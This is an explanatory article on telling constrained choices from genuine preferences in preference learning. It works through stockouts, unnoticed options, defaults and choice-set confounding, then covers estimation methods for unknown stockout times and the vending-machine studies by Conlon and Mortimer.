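# Telling constrained choices from genuine preferences when learning from user behaviour

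## What a choice shows about a preference

Preference learning is the estimation of what people want from records of what they buy, click on, rate or vote for. Shops use it to decide what to stock, music services to decide what to play next, and developers of AI assistants to train models to give answers that users like. The reasoning behind it is what economists call revealed preference. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) gives Paul Samuelson's 1938 version of the rule, which is that a person reveals a preference for x over y by choosing x when y is also available.

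A choice is therefore evidence only about the options that were available. Before the BART railway opened, commuters in the San Francisco Bay Area went to work by car or bus. *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2020) uses this example because the options are so easy to list. A commuter's decision to drive in those years was evidence about how they compared cars with buses, but not about how they felt about trains. Anyone who learned from these decisions without knowing that there was no railway would wrongly conclude that commuters disliked trains.

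The *choice set* is the set of options that a person could have chosen at that moment. The *consideration set* is the part of it that the person noticed and weighed. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe someone who reads only the first page of search results and picks the best item there, while the item they would have liked most is on a later page. That item was in the choice set but not the consideration set, so the click doesn't show which of the two the person prefers. Usage varies, and *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) uses "choice set" for the options the person actually picked from, whether the others were unavailable or overlooked. People can usually also take the *outside option*, which is to choose nothing and leave without buying, clicking or rating.

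A *genuine preference* is what a person would choose with every relevant option available and noticed, no default set and nobody watching. Some dispute this working definition, arguing that people may have no preference independent of how a choice is presented. Nobody observes a choice under exactly those conditions, so a learner (any person or program that estimates preferences from a record of behaviour) has to use a model to infer the genuine preference.

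### The multinomial logit

The most common such model is the multinomial logit. It gives every option a positive number, its attraction, and makes the probability of choosing an option equal to its attraction divided by the total attraction of everything available:

P(j | S) = v_j / (v_0 + sum of v_i over all products i in S)

Here S is the set of products on offer, v_j is the attraction of product j, and v_0 is the attraction of the outside option. *Estimating Primary Demand for Substitutable Products from Sales Transaction Data* (Vulcano, van Ryzin and Ratliff, 2012) fixes v_0 at 1 to set the scale for the other attractions. The formula follows from assuming that each option's utility has a fixed part and a random part, and that the person takes the option with the highest utility. The random parts are independent draws from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. An option's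 attraction is the exponential of the fixed part of its utility.

In this model, the ratio between two options' probabilities depends only on their own attractions, so if one option disappears, the ratios among the others stay the same. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives; in this section we call it the ratio assumption. According to Rodríguez's lecture notes on the model, the psychologist Duncan Luce started from this assumption in 1959 and derived the formula from it. The assumption is convenient because it lets a learner apply what it learned from one shelf to another shelf with different products.

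### A stockout, worked through

Suppose a shop sells two products, A with an attraction of 4 and B with an attraction of 2, and buying nothing has an attraction of 1. With both products on the shelf, the total is 7, so four customers in seven buy A, two buy B and one buys nothing. Seventy customers come in and choose in exactly these proportions. Then A, which is normally on offer, runs out (a stockout). The total attraction falls to 3, and of the next thirty customers, two thirds buy B and one third buy nothing.

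| | A | B | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 70 customers, both products on sale | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Next 30 customers, A sold out | none | 20 | 10 |
| Totals for the day | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| The same 100 customers, had A stayed in stock | 57 | 29 | 14 |

A learner that uses only the totals infers that customers like A and B equally. Splitting the record at the point where A sold out corrects this error. The first seventy customers chose A, B and nothing in a ratio of 4 to 2 to 1. The next thirty chose B over nothing by 2 to 1, which matches the earlier customers' choices but gives no information about A.

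The totals understate demand for the missing item, because customers who want A cannot buy it once the shelf is empty. They also overstate demand for its substitutes, because some of those customers buy B instead. *Demand Estimation Under Incomplete Product Availability* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2008) describes both errors. In the shop, about 17 of the thirty late customers would have taken A. Roughly 11 of those bought B instead and 6 went home, so fewer than half of the twenty late sales of B came from people who wanted B first. Vulcano and colleagues call the 17 spilled demand and the 11 recaptured demand. They cite estimates that airlines recapture between 15 and 55 per cent of passengers whose first choice is closed, and that retailers recapture 45 per cent across eight product categories, so the overstatement of demand for substitutes is seldom small.

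Correcting only the first error creates another. Vulcano and colleagues report a common airline rule that scales up bookings to account for the time a fare was closed. If a fare was open for ten days out of thirty and received twenty bookings, the rule estimates demand at sixty. Applied to the shop, the rule correctly raises A's 40 sales to 57. But it leaves B at 40 and the customers who bought nothing at 20, which makes 117 customers when only 100 came, because it counts the disappointed buyers of A twice.

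In this example the first seventy customers saw the full range, so the answer hardly needed the ratio assumption. Most shops never have everything in stock at once, so one group of customers compares A with B, another compares B with C, and only the ratio assumption connects A to C. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, call this assumption "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". The standard counterexample, which Rodríguez retells, concerns a town where half the people take the train and the other half split evenly between a red bus and a blue bus. If the blue bus stops running, its passengers will surely take the red one, leaving the town evenly split between train and bus. The logit model keeps the two-to-one ratio between the train and the red bus, so it predicts that two thirds of the town will take the train.

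Something similar would happen in the shop if B were nearly a copy of A. Almost all of the disappointed customers would take B, and the thirty late customers would split about 26 to 4, where the model predicts 20 to 10. A learner with a record of the stockout could at least detect the mismatch. Vulcano and colleagues note that the logit has worked well within groups of close rivals, such as brands of ground coffee, and badly where it predicts that passengers will switch from a closed 7 a.m. flight to one twelve hours later.

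### Five ways to constrain a choice

A stockout is the simplest constraint, because the option is absent. It is also the easiest to correct for, as long as someone recorded what was on sale. Conlon and Mortimer could do this because the vending machines they studied reported their stock by radio.

Customers can also fail to notice an option that is available. If A is on the bottom shelf and 30 of every 100 customers don't see it, the day's totals are again 40, 40 and 20. A stock log can't reveal the problem, because A was on the shelf all day. Barseghyan and colleagues give the example of computer buyers. A researcher can be certain that no buyer knew of every computer for sale, but can't observe which ones a given buyer knew of.

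Crawford and colleagues used simulations to measure the error that both of these constraints cause. They generated choices for 1,000 people, ten choices each from at most five options, and gave everyone the same sensitivity, 2, to one feature of the options. Then they fitted a logit that wrongly assumed everyone had all five options. When a tenth of the people lacked one option at random, the estimated sensitivity was 11 per cent too low. It was 36 per cent too low when half of them lacked one option, and 57 per cent too low when 30 per cent of them had only two options. A more flexible model, which lets sensitivity vary from person to person, estimated the average more accurately. But it also produced a wide spread of estimated tastes, although everyone's tastes were identical. This is arguably the more troubling result, since personalised systems exist to find such differences.

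Data on real purchases suggest that ignoring limits on what buyers considered can bias estimates of their preferences in either direction. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) estimates the share each brand would have if every buyer considered every brand. Allowing for choice sets that the researcher cannot see lowers one brand's estimated share from 29 to 10 per cent in one market and raises the same brand's from 28 to 35 per cent in another.

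A default can lead people not to choose an option that is available and that they have noticed, because they get the default unless they act, and many do not act. A default is a *frame*, a feature of the choice situation that changes choices but not preferences. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, observe that such effects "cast doubt on the welfare conclusions drawn from revealed preference analysis". A learner cannot treat a default as a missing product, because all the options are available.

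An option can also be available but embarrassing to choose in front of others. A customer who would rather not ask a clerk for A may settle for B, so the record reflects both how much the customer likes A and how embarrassing it is to ask for it. If the clerk is always there, the logit may fit this record perfectly. Its estimated attractions will then predict future sales at the same counter, but they will be misleading if the shop moves online, where customers don't have to ask a clerk.

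The remaining constraint arises when a system has already guessed a person's taste and withholds options that do not fit the guess. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021) call the resulting bias choice set confounding, and illustrate it with pets in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*. In their example, 25 per cent of a population are cat people, who choose a cat 75 per cent of the time and a dog otherwise. The rest are dog people, who choose a dog 75 per cent of the time and a cat otherwise. Nobody wants a fish. Only 25 per cent of cat people are offered a fish as well as a cat and a dog, compared with 75 per cent of dog people. If everyone were offered the same animals, 62.5 per cent would choose a dog, with or without the fish. In the recorded choices, the figure is 50 per cent among people offered two animals and 70 per cent among those offered three, so adding a fish appears to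 make dogs more appealing.

Splitting the record by what was on offer worked for the shop, but it gives two wrong answers for the pets. The shop's late customers had the same tastes as its early ones, because when A ran out depended on the order in which people happened to arrive. Conlon and Mortimer rely on this. Among the pets, the menu depends on the taste, so each part of the split record holds a different mixture of people. Tomlinson and colleagues think this problem has already misled researchers. In two widely used surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops, the available options seemed to change people's tastes, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the model accounted for who the travellers were.

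### When no amount of data is enough

Now suppose the shop records only that 40 customers bought A, 40 bought B and 20 bought nothing, and not what was in stock. One explanation is that customers like A and B equally, with attractions of 2 for A, 2 for B and 1 for nothing, and that both products were on the shelf all day. Another is that they like A twice as much as B, with attractions of 4, 2 and 1, and that A was missing for 30 of every 100 customers. Both explanations produce the same totals, so the preferences are not *identified*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind could not single out one answer.

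The totals do rule out some answers. If B never ran out and the logit holds, B's attraction is 2, because 40 customers bought B and 20 left. A's attraction must be at least 2, since shortages can only have lowered its sales. It is 4 if A was missing for 30% of customers and 12 if A was missing for 50%. It grows without limit as the share approaches 60%, where everyone who found A would have bought it. Econometricians call this kind of result partial identification.

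Tills also don't record customers who leave without buying, and Vulcano and colleagues show that this alone prevents sales data from uniquely identifying preferences. If A, B and leaving without buying have attractions of 4, 2 and 1, and only B is left for late customers, then 70 early and 30 late customers give early sales of 40 for A and 20 for B, and late sales of 20 for B. Attractions of 8, 4 and 1 with 65 early and 25 late customers give the same sales. The sales determine how A compares with B but not how either compares with leaving without buying, so Vulcano and colleagues need an outside estimate of the shop's market share.

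At the extreme, the person had or noticed only one option. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) notes that the choice then "is silent about preferences". A learner who sees only the choice cannot tell this case from a free choice among all the options, so the learner needs some assumption from outside the record. Barseghyan and colleagues assume only that everyone chose from at least a known minimum number of options, which must be two or more, and find that this can rule out some preferences.

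Masatlioglu and colleagues instead assume that removing an option a person had not noticed leaves the consideration set unchanged. Suppose someone chooses x when y is available, but chooses something else once y is removed. Then y must have been in the consideration set, so the person preferred x to y. This inference requires a record of choices both with and without y. The assumption can also fail on a crowded shelf, where removing one unnoticed product may make another visible.

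## Vending machines that sell out at unknown times

Correcting the shop's totals was easy because the record showed when A ran out. Most retailers have no such record. They count the stock when they refill a machine or shelf and again at the next visit. If a slot is empty at the second count, the retailer knows that the product sold out in between, but not when it sold out or how many customers found it gone. The method of Vulcano and colleagues needs a record of what was on sale in each period, so it doesn't cover a product that sells out partway through a period.

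Computerised stock records can be wrong about what is on the shelf. Musalem, Olivares and colleagues (2010), in *Structural Estimation of the Effect of Out-of-Stocks*, point out that many of these systems count units in the back room as available even when the shelf is empty. They also cite research that found large gaps between recorded and actual stock. By their account, about 8 per cent of products in American and European shops are out of stock at any time.

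Learning only from periods in which nothing sold out makes demand estimates too low, because products sell out when demand is high and the remaining periods are the slow ones. The methods below keep the periods in which something sold out and estimate what probably happened in them.

### Filling in the missing times

*Estimation of Consumer Demand with Stock-Out Based Substitution* (Anupindi, Dada and Gupta, 1998) treats the stockout times as missing data and uses a standard statistical procedure called expectation-maximization. The procedure starts from a guess about customers' preferences and alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses the current guess to estimate how sales divided between the periods before and after the stockout. The maximization step re-estimates the preferences as if that division had been observed. The new estimates replace the guess, and the two steps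 repeat until the estimates stop changing.

A small example shows how the expectation step works. A machine holds one unit of A and plenty of B. Three customers come, and by the end of the day one has bought A, one has bought B and one has bought nothing. The current guess is that the attraction is 2 for A, 1 for B and 1 for buying nothing. While A is in stock, a customer buys A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/4 and nothing with probability 1/4. Once A sells out, a customer buys B with probability 1/2 and nothing with probability 1/2.

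| Who bought A | Probability of this record | Share of the total | Customers who found A gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First customer | 2 × (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2) = 4/16 | 4/7 | 2 |
| Second customer | 2 × (1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/16 | 2/7 | 1 |
| Third customer | 2 × (1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2) = 1/16 | 1/7 | 0 |

The factor of 2 comes from the two possible orders of the other two customers. A most likely sold early, because every customer who came before A's buyer must have passed up a popular product. On average, 2 × 4/7 + 1 × 2/7 = 10/7 customers found A gone, and the other 11/7 had the full choice. The sale of B came before the stockout with probability 2/7 and after it with probability 5/7.

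The maximization step now treats these fractions as sales. Of the 11/7 customers with the full choice, one bought A, a share of 7/11. This share implies an attraction of 3.5, well above the initial guess of 2. If the procedure ran on this one day alone, the estimate would keep rising forever, because a single period in which A sold out puts no upper limit on how popular A is. Musalem and colleagues describe the same ambiguity, in which the product may have been mildly popular and sold out late, or very popular and sold out early.

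Data from other periods can resolve this. Suppose that on a second day A never ran out, and two customers bought A, one bought B and one bought nothing. Starting again from 2, the estimate of A's attraction now moves to 2.33 and then settles at about 2.38. A learner that ignored the stockout would have counted three sales of A, two of B and two customers who bought nothing over the two days, and put A's attraction at 1.5.

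Each round of the procedure fits the data at least as well as the one before. But it can stop at a local optimum, so Conlon and Mortimer ran it from several starting points and kept the best result. It can also be slow when much of the data is missing.

Larger machines need a more general version of the table. If A starts with y units and each customer who finds it buys it with probability p, the chance that exactly r other customers came before the last unit sold is proportional to

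C(y + r − 1, r) × (1 − p)^r

where C(y + r − 1, r) counts the orders in which those r customers and the first y − 1 buyers of A could have arrived. With one unit and p = 1/2, the chance halves with each additional customer, as in the table. Only the number of customers before the stockout matters, so the calculation stays short as long as one product sells out. When several sell out in the same period, the procedure has to consider every combination of times. Anupindi and colleagues carried out the calculation for up to two stockouts per period, and Conlon and Mortimer for up to three.

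Anupindi and colleagues applied the method to daily records from drinks machines in a midwestern American city, all stocked with the same six brands. Six brands can form 63 sets of available products, and the model has separate purchase rates for each set, which was more than the data could support. They therefore restricted how customers could substitute. They found that observed sales were a biased measure of demand even for brands that hardly ever sold out, because those brands gained extra sales when other brands ran out.

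### Fifty-four snack machines in Arizona

Conlon and Mortimer applied expectation-maximization to a much richer record, from 54 snack machines on the campus of Arizona State University. The machines transmitted sales and stock data by radio about every four hours during the spring semesters of 2003 and 2004. Prices never changed, there were no promotions and no product could sit in a back room, so most of the variation in what customers could buy came from stockouts. The study appeared in a journal in 2013, and the figures below are from the May 2010 revision of the working paper.

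Even with readings every four hours, about 17 per cent of the data came from periods in which something sold out at an unknown moment. Most products were out of stock no more than 2 or 3 per cent of the time, but chocolate doughnuts were unavailable about a fifth of the time.

Conlon and Mortimer estimated preferences in three ways: assuming that every product in a machine's range was always available, dropping the periods with a stockout at an unknown time, and keeping those periods but using expectation-maximization to account for the unknown timing. They repeated the comparison with two models that relax the ratio assumption. The nested logit sorts products into groups, such as chips and chocolate, and lets a customer who finds one product sold out favour another from the same group. The random-coefficients logit lets customers differ in how much they like fat, salt and sugar, so people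 who wanted a salty snack that sold out tend to switch to another salty snack.

They then used each set of estimates to simulate a week at a busy machine with 35 products and 4,500 passers-by, once with the machine full and once with the two best sellers in each of five categories missing all week.

| | Always available | Ambiguous periods dropped | Expectation-maximization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly sales, full machine (nested logit) | 245 | 229 | 252 |
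| Weekly sales, full machine (random coefficients) | 244 | 229 | 250 |
| Profit lost with ten products missing (nested logit) | $33.01 | $45.48 | $35.62 |
| Profit lost with ten products missing (random coefficients) | $36.19 | $47.36 | $40.40 |

The corrected losses are 8 per cent larger than the uncorrected ones under the nested logit and 12 per cent larger under random coefficients. Conlon and Mortimer note that vending companies have profit margins below 4 per cent, so an error of this size matters to them. As expected, the largest corrections to predicted sales are for products that often sold out. Predicted sales of chocolate doughnuts, which sold out most, rise from 8.75 to 10.63 a week under the nested logit, while those of most chocolate bars hardly change.

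Dropping the ambiguous periods was worse than ignoring stockouts. It predicted the lowest sales for a full machine, as expected when slow periods are selected. It also overstated the lost profit, because it implied that only 3 to 10 per cent of customers who found their product missing would buy something else, compared with 25 to 36 per cent after the correction.

The errors within categories are larger than those in the totals. When the model assumed full availability, the nested logit predicted that other chips would make up 83 per cent of the sales lost when the two leading brands of chips ran out. The correction lowered this figure to 21 per cent and raised the predicted loss on chips from $2.41 to $10.32. The uncorrected figure was too high because customers who settled for another brand made the brands look interchangeable. In chocolate, the correction raised the figure from 28 to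 48 per cent. For pastries, the uncorrected model implausibly predicted that removing doughnuts and Pop-Tarts would reduce sales of the remaining pastries. A system that used the uncorrected estimates to choose substitutes for a missing snack would therefore err in different directions for different categories.

The 8 to 12 per cent comes from comparing models and measures how much the correction changes the prediction. Nobody observed how much profit the machines actually lost, so the figure doesn't show how accurate the corrected prediction is.

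### Sampling the order of purchases

Expectation-maximization becomes unwieldy when many products sell out in the same period, as happened with the shampoo sales that Musalem and colleagues studied. They had records of each shop's sales in a period, its stock at the start and end, and the number of customers. They used a computer to draw complete sequences of purchases at random, with likelier sequences drawn more often, rather than average over every possible set of stockout times.

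The sampler starts with any order that fits the record. It then pairs up customers at random and proposes exchanging the choices of each pair. An exchange doesn't change the day's totals, but it can change when a product sold out, and therefore what the customers in between could have bought. The sampler computes the probability of the record under each of the two orders and accepts the exchange with a probability equal to the new order's value divided by the sum of both.

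In the three-customer case, suppose the current order is A, then B, then nothing, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. Exchanging the first and last choices changes the order to nothing, then B, then A, which has a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/32. The sampler makes this exchange with probability (1/32) / (1/32 + 1/8) = 1/5. Over many proposed exchanges, it spends 4/7 of its time on orders in which A went first, which matches the direct calculation in the table.

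Between rounds of exchanges, the program also draws new values for customers' tastes, given the current order. It ends up with many plausible tastes and stockout times, and their spread shows how uncertain each estimate is. The procedure is no more complicated when ten products sell out than when one does. It also doesn't require exact stock counts, only whether each product was on the shelf at the start and end of the period, which an employee can check by walking past.

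Musalem and colleagues also worried that managers' ordering decisions could bias the estimates, a problem separate from timing. A store manager who expects a busy week for some shampoo orders more of it, so the starting stock depends on demand. They added an equation for the manager's decision to the model and estimated everything together. After they allowed for seasons and promotions, the estimates for shampoo were almost identical with and without this equation. They then used the model to work out which temporary price cuts on the remaining products would best recover sales lost to a stockout, and found that the results contradicted simple rules in common use.

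In *Joint Estimation of Discrete Choice Model and Arrival Rate*, Shao and Kleywegt (2020) reduce the work by grouping all the orders of purchases in which products sell out in the same sequence. They then sample the sell-out sequences, which are far fewer than the possible orders of purchases. In their simulations, too, ignoring stockouts seriously biased the estimates.

### Replacing the orders with independent clocks

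Sampling takes time and gives only approximate answers. *Demand Estimation with Unobserved Stockout Substitution* (Wang, Jiang and Chen, 2026) gives a way to calculate the probability of a record exactly, without listing or sampling the possible orders of purchases. Its example has eight customers and three products, with two, three and two units in stock. The two products with two units each sell out, the other sells one unit, and three customers buy nothing. This record fits 1,680 possible orders, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities. The number of orders grows exponentially with the number of customers.

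The shortcut uses a result that Zhou, Wang and Zhang published in 2026. It replaces the queue of customers with independent clocks, one for each product and one for buying nothing. Each clock rings at random moments, at an average rate equal to its option's attraction, and each ring stands for a customer who chooses that option. If A's clock has a rate of 2 and the clocks for B and for buying nothing each have a rate of 1, the next ring comes from A with probability 2/4, the same as in the logit. After A sells out, its clock keeps ringing, but the rings no longer count. The next ring that counts comes from B with probability 1/2, the same as in the logit with A removed.

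The match depends on the ratio assumption, because the clocks for B and for buying nothing keep the same rates when A sells out. It also depends on the clocks being memoryless, meaning the time since a clock last rang doesn't affect when it will ring next.

In the queue, the sale of the last A changes what every later customer can buy, so the sales of all the products depend on one another. The clocks don't affect one another, so we can calculate a probability for each option separately at any given time t and multiply them. The clock of a product still in stock must have rung exactly as many times as the product sold, while the clock of a product that sold out must have rung at least as many times as there were units, no matter when. For the three customers, the probability that A's clock has rung at least once is 1 − e^(−2t). The probability that B's clock has rung exactly once is t e^(−t),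 and the probability is the same for the clock for buying nothing.

The time t is part of the mathematics and not something that anyone observed, so the method adds up over every possible t. That is the one-dimensional integral. The result is the average time that the clocks spend in a state that matches the record. Multiplying by the combined rate of the clocks that still count, here 1 + 1 = 2, turns this time into the probability of ever reaching that state:

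2 × ∫ (1 − e^(−2t)) × t e^(−t) × t e^(−t) dt = 7/16, for t from 0 to infinity

The three rows of the earlier table also add up to 7/16. With 2,000 products, there are 2,000 factors to multiply inside the integral, but still only one variable, t, to integrate over. The amount of computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of products and the number of periods.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated sales. When the number of customers was known, it estimated the attractions of 2,000 products from 2,000 periods in about a minute, with a typical error of 2 per cent per product. When it also had to estimate the number of customers, it took 5 to 9.5 minutes. A sampler like Musalem and colleagues' took 2.5 to 10 minutes for just ten products. Fitting a logit that ignored stockouts was fastest, but more data didn't reduce its errors, which were about 13 per cent when a quarter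 of the products sold out in a typical period and about 27 per cent when half did.

The simulated customers all followed the logit model, so the tests show that the method recovers the right answer when its assumptions hold, but not how well it would work with real customers who violate the ratio assumption.

### A bias that remains when every time is known

Wang and colleagues cite *When Less Data Is Better* (Liu, Rusmevichientong and Wang, 2026), which reports that the standard estimates of the logit's choice probabilities are biased even when the learner sees every choice and every stockout time. Leaving out each purchase that emptied a slot removes the bias.

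This happens because customers' choices determine when A sells out, so the timing is not as random as Conlon and Mortimer assume. The period when A is available always ends with someone buying A, which makes A look more popular than it is.

Suppose a slot holds two units of A, each customer who finds A in stock has a 50 per cent chance of buying one, and customers keep coming until both are sold. A quarter of the time, the first two customers both buy A, so the share of customers who buy it is 100 per cent. Another quarter of the time, it takes three customers to sell both units, and the share is two thirds. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the share is 61 per cent, although the true figure is 50. Leaving out the last buyer, who emptied the slot, changes the shares to one out of one, one out of two, one out of three and so on, and their average is exactly 50 per cent.

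This works because the customers who remain could have come in any order, so A's share among them is the probability, given the record, that the first customer bought A. The first customer always found a full slot, so on average this probability equals the true one. The slot must start with at least two units, since with only one there would be no purchases of A left to count.

In this example the bias comes from short records. If the learner pools a hundred refills before calculating the share, the average is 50.1 per cent even with the last purchases included. The bias is a greater danger for products that sell a few units at a time, or for systems that estimate each machine and week separately. Leaving out one purchase for each stockout removes this bias, but dropping the entire period, as in the Arizona comparison, introduces another.

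### What the methods assume about customers

| Method | Number of customers | Where customers go when a product is gone | Unknown stockout times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anupindi and colleagues | Estimated | To one other product, or away | Averaged, up to two stockouts per period |
| Conlon and Mortimer | Assumed | Nested or random-coefficients logit | Averaged, up to three stockouts per period |
| Musalem and colleagues | Taken from other data | Random-coefficients logit | Sampled |
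| Shao and Kleywegt | Estimated | Any discrete choice model | Listed or sampled by sequence of stockouts |
| Wang and colleagues | Known or estimated | Plain logit | Calculated exactly |

Every method requires a count or estimate of how many people came, including those who left with nothing. Conlon and Mortimer had no count of passers-by, so they assumed 360 people a day at a machine with average sales and adjusted the figure for busier and quieter machines, nights and weekends. Musalem and colleagues suggest using a shop's total number of transactions or the local population.

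Vulcano and colleagues showed that sales alone don't reveal the number. Letham, Letham and Rudin (2015), in *Bayesian Inference of Arrival Rate and Substitution Behavior from Sales Transaction Data*, call this a serious disadvantage of the logit model. Wang and colleagues prove that a learner can recover the number with two or more products if the average number of customers is the same in every period. Stockouts then supply the missing information, because when product A runs out, some of its sales move to product B and the rest are lost. The proportion lost shows how attractive customers find leaving.

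The proof applies to unlimited data, and with limited data the estimates can be poor. Wang and colleagues tested their method, without a customer count, against a plain logit that ignored stockouts but was given the true average number of customers. In simulations with up to 100 products, a quarter of which sold out in a typical period, the plain logit was more accurate in ten of twelve settings. When half of the products sold out, their method was always more accurate. A retailer with few stockouts may therefore gain more from a sensor that counts passers-by than from a better correction for stockouts.

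The methods also assume that the same kinds of customers come before and after a stockout. Conlon and Mortimer give the example of a machine with very different customers in the morning and the afternoon. If customers who prefer chips come in the morning and the chips sell out by noon, afternoon sales of chocolate look like substitution, even though the afternoon customers wanted chocolate all along. The model can include several types of customer, but the learner then needs to know how the types relate to the stockouts, which it can't learn from stock counts.

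A customer may also respond to an empty shelf by postponing the purchase. Musalem and colleagues list this response, but they set out to measure only substitution and lost sales. Someone who comes back for the same shampoo after the next delivery then counts as a lost sale in one period and as new demand in the next.

The assumption about substitution is the hardest to drop, because the exact calculation depends on it. If tastes vary between customers, the ratio between two products' sales changes when another product runs out, and the clocks no longer reproduce the choices. Wang and colleagues think it unlikely that a one-dimensional formula exists for such models. Anyone who wants more realistic substitution has to return to averaging or sampling, and still has to choose a model. In Arizona, the choice of model mattered about as much as the correction for stockouts. With the same data and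 the same treatment of stockouts, the nested logit predicted that 36 per cent of customers who found their product sold out would buy another, while the random-coefficients logit predicted 25 per cent.

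## Snacks removed on purpose from Chicago vending machines

In Arizona, nobody could check which model was right about what customers did when their snack was sold out. A more direct test is to remove a popular snack and see what people buy. *Effects of Product Availability* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2010) reports doing this with 60 snack machines in Chicago office buildings, where most customers worked for law firms and insurance companies. Ordinary sales records revealed little about this because Mark Vend, the company that ran the machines, had promised its clients few stockouts, and Snickers was nearly always in stock.

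Between June 2007 and September 2008, Mark Vend's drivers carried out eight removals, each lasting about two and a half to three weeks. In six of them, the drivers removed one best seller (Snickers, Peanut M&Ms, Doritos, Cheetos, Zoo Animal Crackers or Famous Amos chocolate chip cookies). In the other two, they removed a pair, either Snickers and Peanut M&Ms or Doritos and Cheetos. A card in front of the empty slot read "This product is temporarily unavailable. We apologize for any inconvenience." Conlon and Mortimer hoped the card would limit any effect on later sales, and Mark Vend wanted it to reduce phone calls.

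The drivers emptied the slot in every machine at a site, because otherwise customers might have gone from floor to floor looking for the missing snack. This left no machines in the same building for comparison. Conlon and Mortimer compared each removal week with four ordinary weeks at the same site, chosen from three years of records by matching rather than randomization. They wanted weeks with about the same number of customers but couldn't count customers, so for the Snickers removal they matched on sales of products such as chips and pretzels. If removing Snickers doesn't change anyone's chance of buying pretzels, two weeks with equal pretzel sales probably had about equal numbers of customers.

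### Where the Snickers buyers went

When Snickers were removed, their weekly sales fell by 321. Twix rose from 188 to 297 and Peanut M&Ms from 360 to 478, while total sales fell by only 8, from about 5,850. When Peanut M&Ms were removed instead, their weekly sales fell by 318, and combined sales of Snickers, plain M&Ms, Twix, salted peanuts and Raisinets rose by 265.

The *diversion ratio* is the share of a removed product's buyers who move to a given substitute:

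diversion ratio = extra sales of the substitute / lost sales of the removed product

For Twix, this is 109.5 / 321.4, or 34 per cent. Competition authorities use the ratio to assess mergers, but they usually ask where buyers would go after a price rise, which can give a different answer from a removal. *An Experimental Approach to Merger Evaluation* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2013) gives the example of the Toyota Prius. Buyers who leave after a small price rise might choose other cheap, fuel-efficient cars, while those who leave only at a much higher price might choose luxury cars. A removal affects every buyer, so it measures the average second choice.

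The Snickers ratios cannot all be right. Some products gained a total of 482 sales a week, or 150 per cent of the lost Snickers sales, although a customer who cannot buy a Snickers bar should buy at most one replacement. Other products lost sales, including Skittles, which fell by a quarter, although there is no obvious reason why removing Snickers would make people buy fewer Skittles.

Conlon and Mortimer (2019), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, reanalysed four of the removals with different control weeks and tried to reduce this noise. Their raw ratio for Twix was 41.2 per cent, but a group of Nestlé sweets scored 89.5 per cent. The Nestlé figure rested on about 10 lost Snickers sales, compared with 702 for Twix. They therefore blended each ratio with a prior guess based on market shares:

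blended ratio = (m × prior guess + extra sales) / (m + lost sales)

Here m is the number of lost sales that the guess counts as. When m is 64, the Nestlé ratio falls to 12.4 per cent and the Twix ratio falls only to 37.9 per cent.

Conlon and Mortimer then gave the guess almost no weight, but required that no ratio be negative and that all of them, including the share of customers who buy nothing, add to 100 per cent. This cut the Twix ratio to 15.9 per cent and the Nestlé ratio to 0.7 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for Twix runs only from 14.3 to 17.5 per cent, but it is calculated on the assumption that these requirements hold. They advise caution because the requirements affect the results so much.

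| | Matched weeks | Reanalysis, raw | Reanalysis, adding up to 100% | Random-coefficients logit | Nested logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To Peanut M&Ms | 37% | 39% | 18% | 10% | 12% |
| To Twix | 34% | 41% | 16% | 5% | 5% |
| To nothing | 3% | 48% | 23% | 23% | 49% |

### What the models missed

The last two columns come from the 2010 study, in which Conlon and Mortimer fitted the same kinds of model as in Arizona to the Chicago sales and simulated a week without Snickers. Both models predict too little switching to the closest substitutes, even compared with the lowest experimental estimates, and tend to predict too much switching to other products. For the actual removal weeks, the nested logit predicted a 9 per cent rise in Twix sales, but sales in the machines rose by 58 per cent. The models missed this pattern even though they were fitted to data that included those weeks.

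One likely reason is that the random-coefficients logit accounted for fat, salt and sugar, but not for whether a snack contained peanuts. Salted peanuts are also a problem for the nested logit, which has to put each product in one group. They gained sales when either Snickers or Doritos was removed, yet Snickers and Doritos did not substitute for each other.

In the 2013 version, Conlon and Mortimer added the missing trait by letting tastes for nuts vary, but the gap remained. For the weeks when Snickers and Peanut M&Ms were both gone, diversion to Twix was 14.2 per cent in the experiment, 6.4 per cent in the random-coefficients logit and 4.3 per cent in the nested logit. Another possible reason for the gap is that these models relax the ratio assumption only in part. Among customers with identical tastes for the listed traits, the random-coefficients logit still spreads the buyers of a missing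 product in proportion to how attractive the remaining products are. *Estimating Preferences and Substitution Patterns from Second-Choice Data Alone* (Conlon, Mortimer and Sarkis, 2023) proposes a model that learns directly from second choices and doesn't need traits to explain them.

Snickers and Twix were nearly always on sale together, so a model has to infer how they compete from how sales of each change when a third product, such as Raisinets, is added or removed. But Mark Vend decides where to stock Raisinets, and probably stocks them where people like them, so this evidence is subject to choice set confounding, as with the pets.

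Conlon and Mortimer refitted the 2010 models without the data from the removals to see how much the removals had contributed. The estimated spread in customers' taste for sugar fell from 5.25 to 2.91, and chocolate and other sweets looked less like substitutes for one another. The estimates for salty snacks changed much less. Ordinary restocking had already produced 578 combinations of salty snacks, but only 262 of sweets. The removals raised the number for sweets to 427. Records without deliberate removals were therefore fairly informative about products whose availability varied, but poor on best sellers that were always in stock.

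### Where the experiment went wrong

When Peanut M&Ms were removed, total sales rose by 54 a week. Conlon and Mortimer think this was because matching failed to remove all the differences in demand between the weeks, not because people buy more snacks when a favourite is missing. Both logit models rule out such a rise because they assume that removing a product can only increase the number of people who buy nothing.

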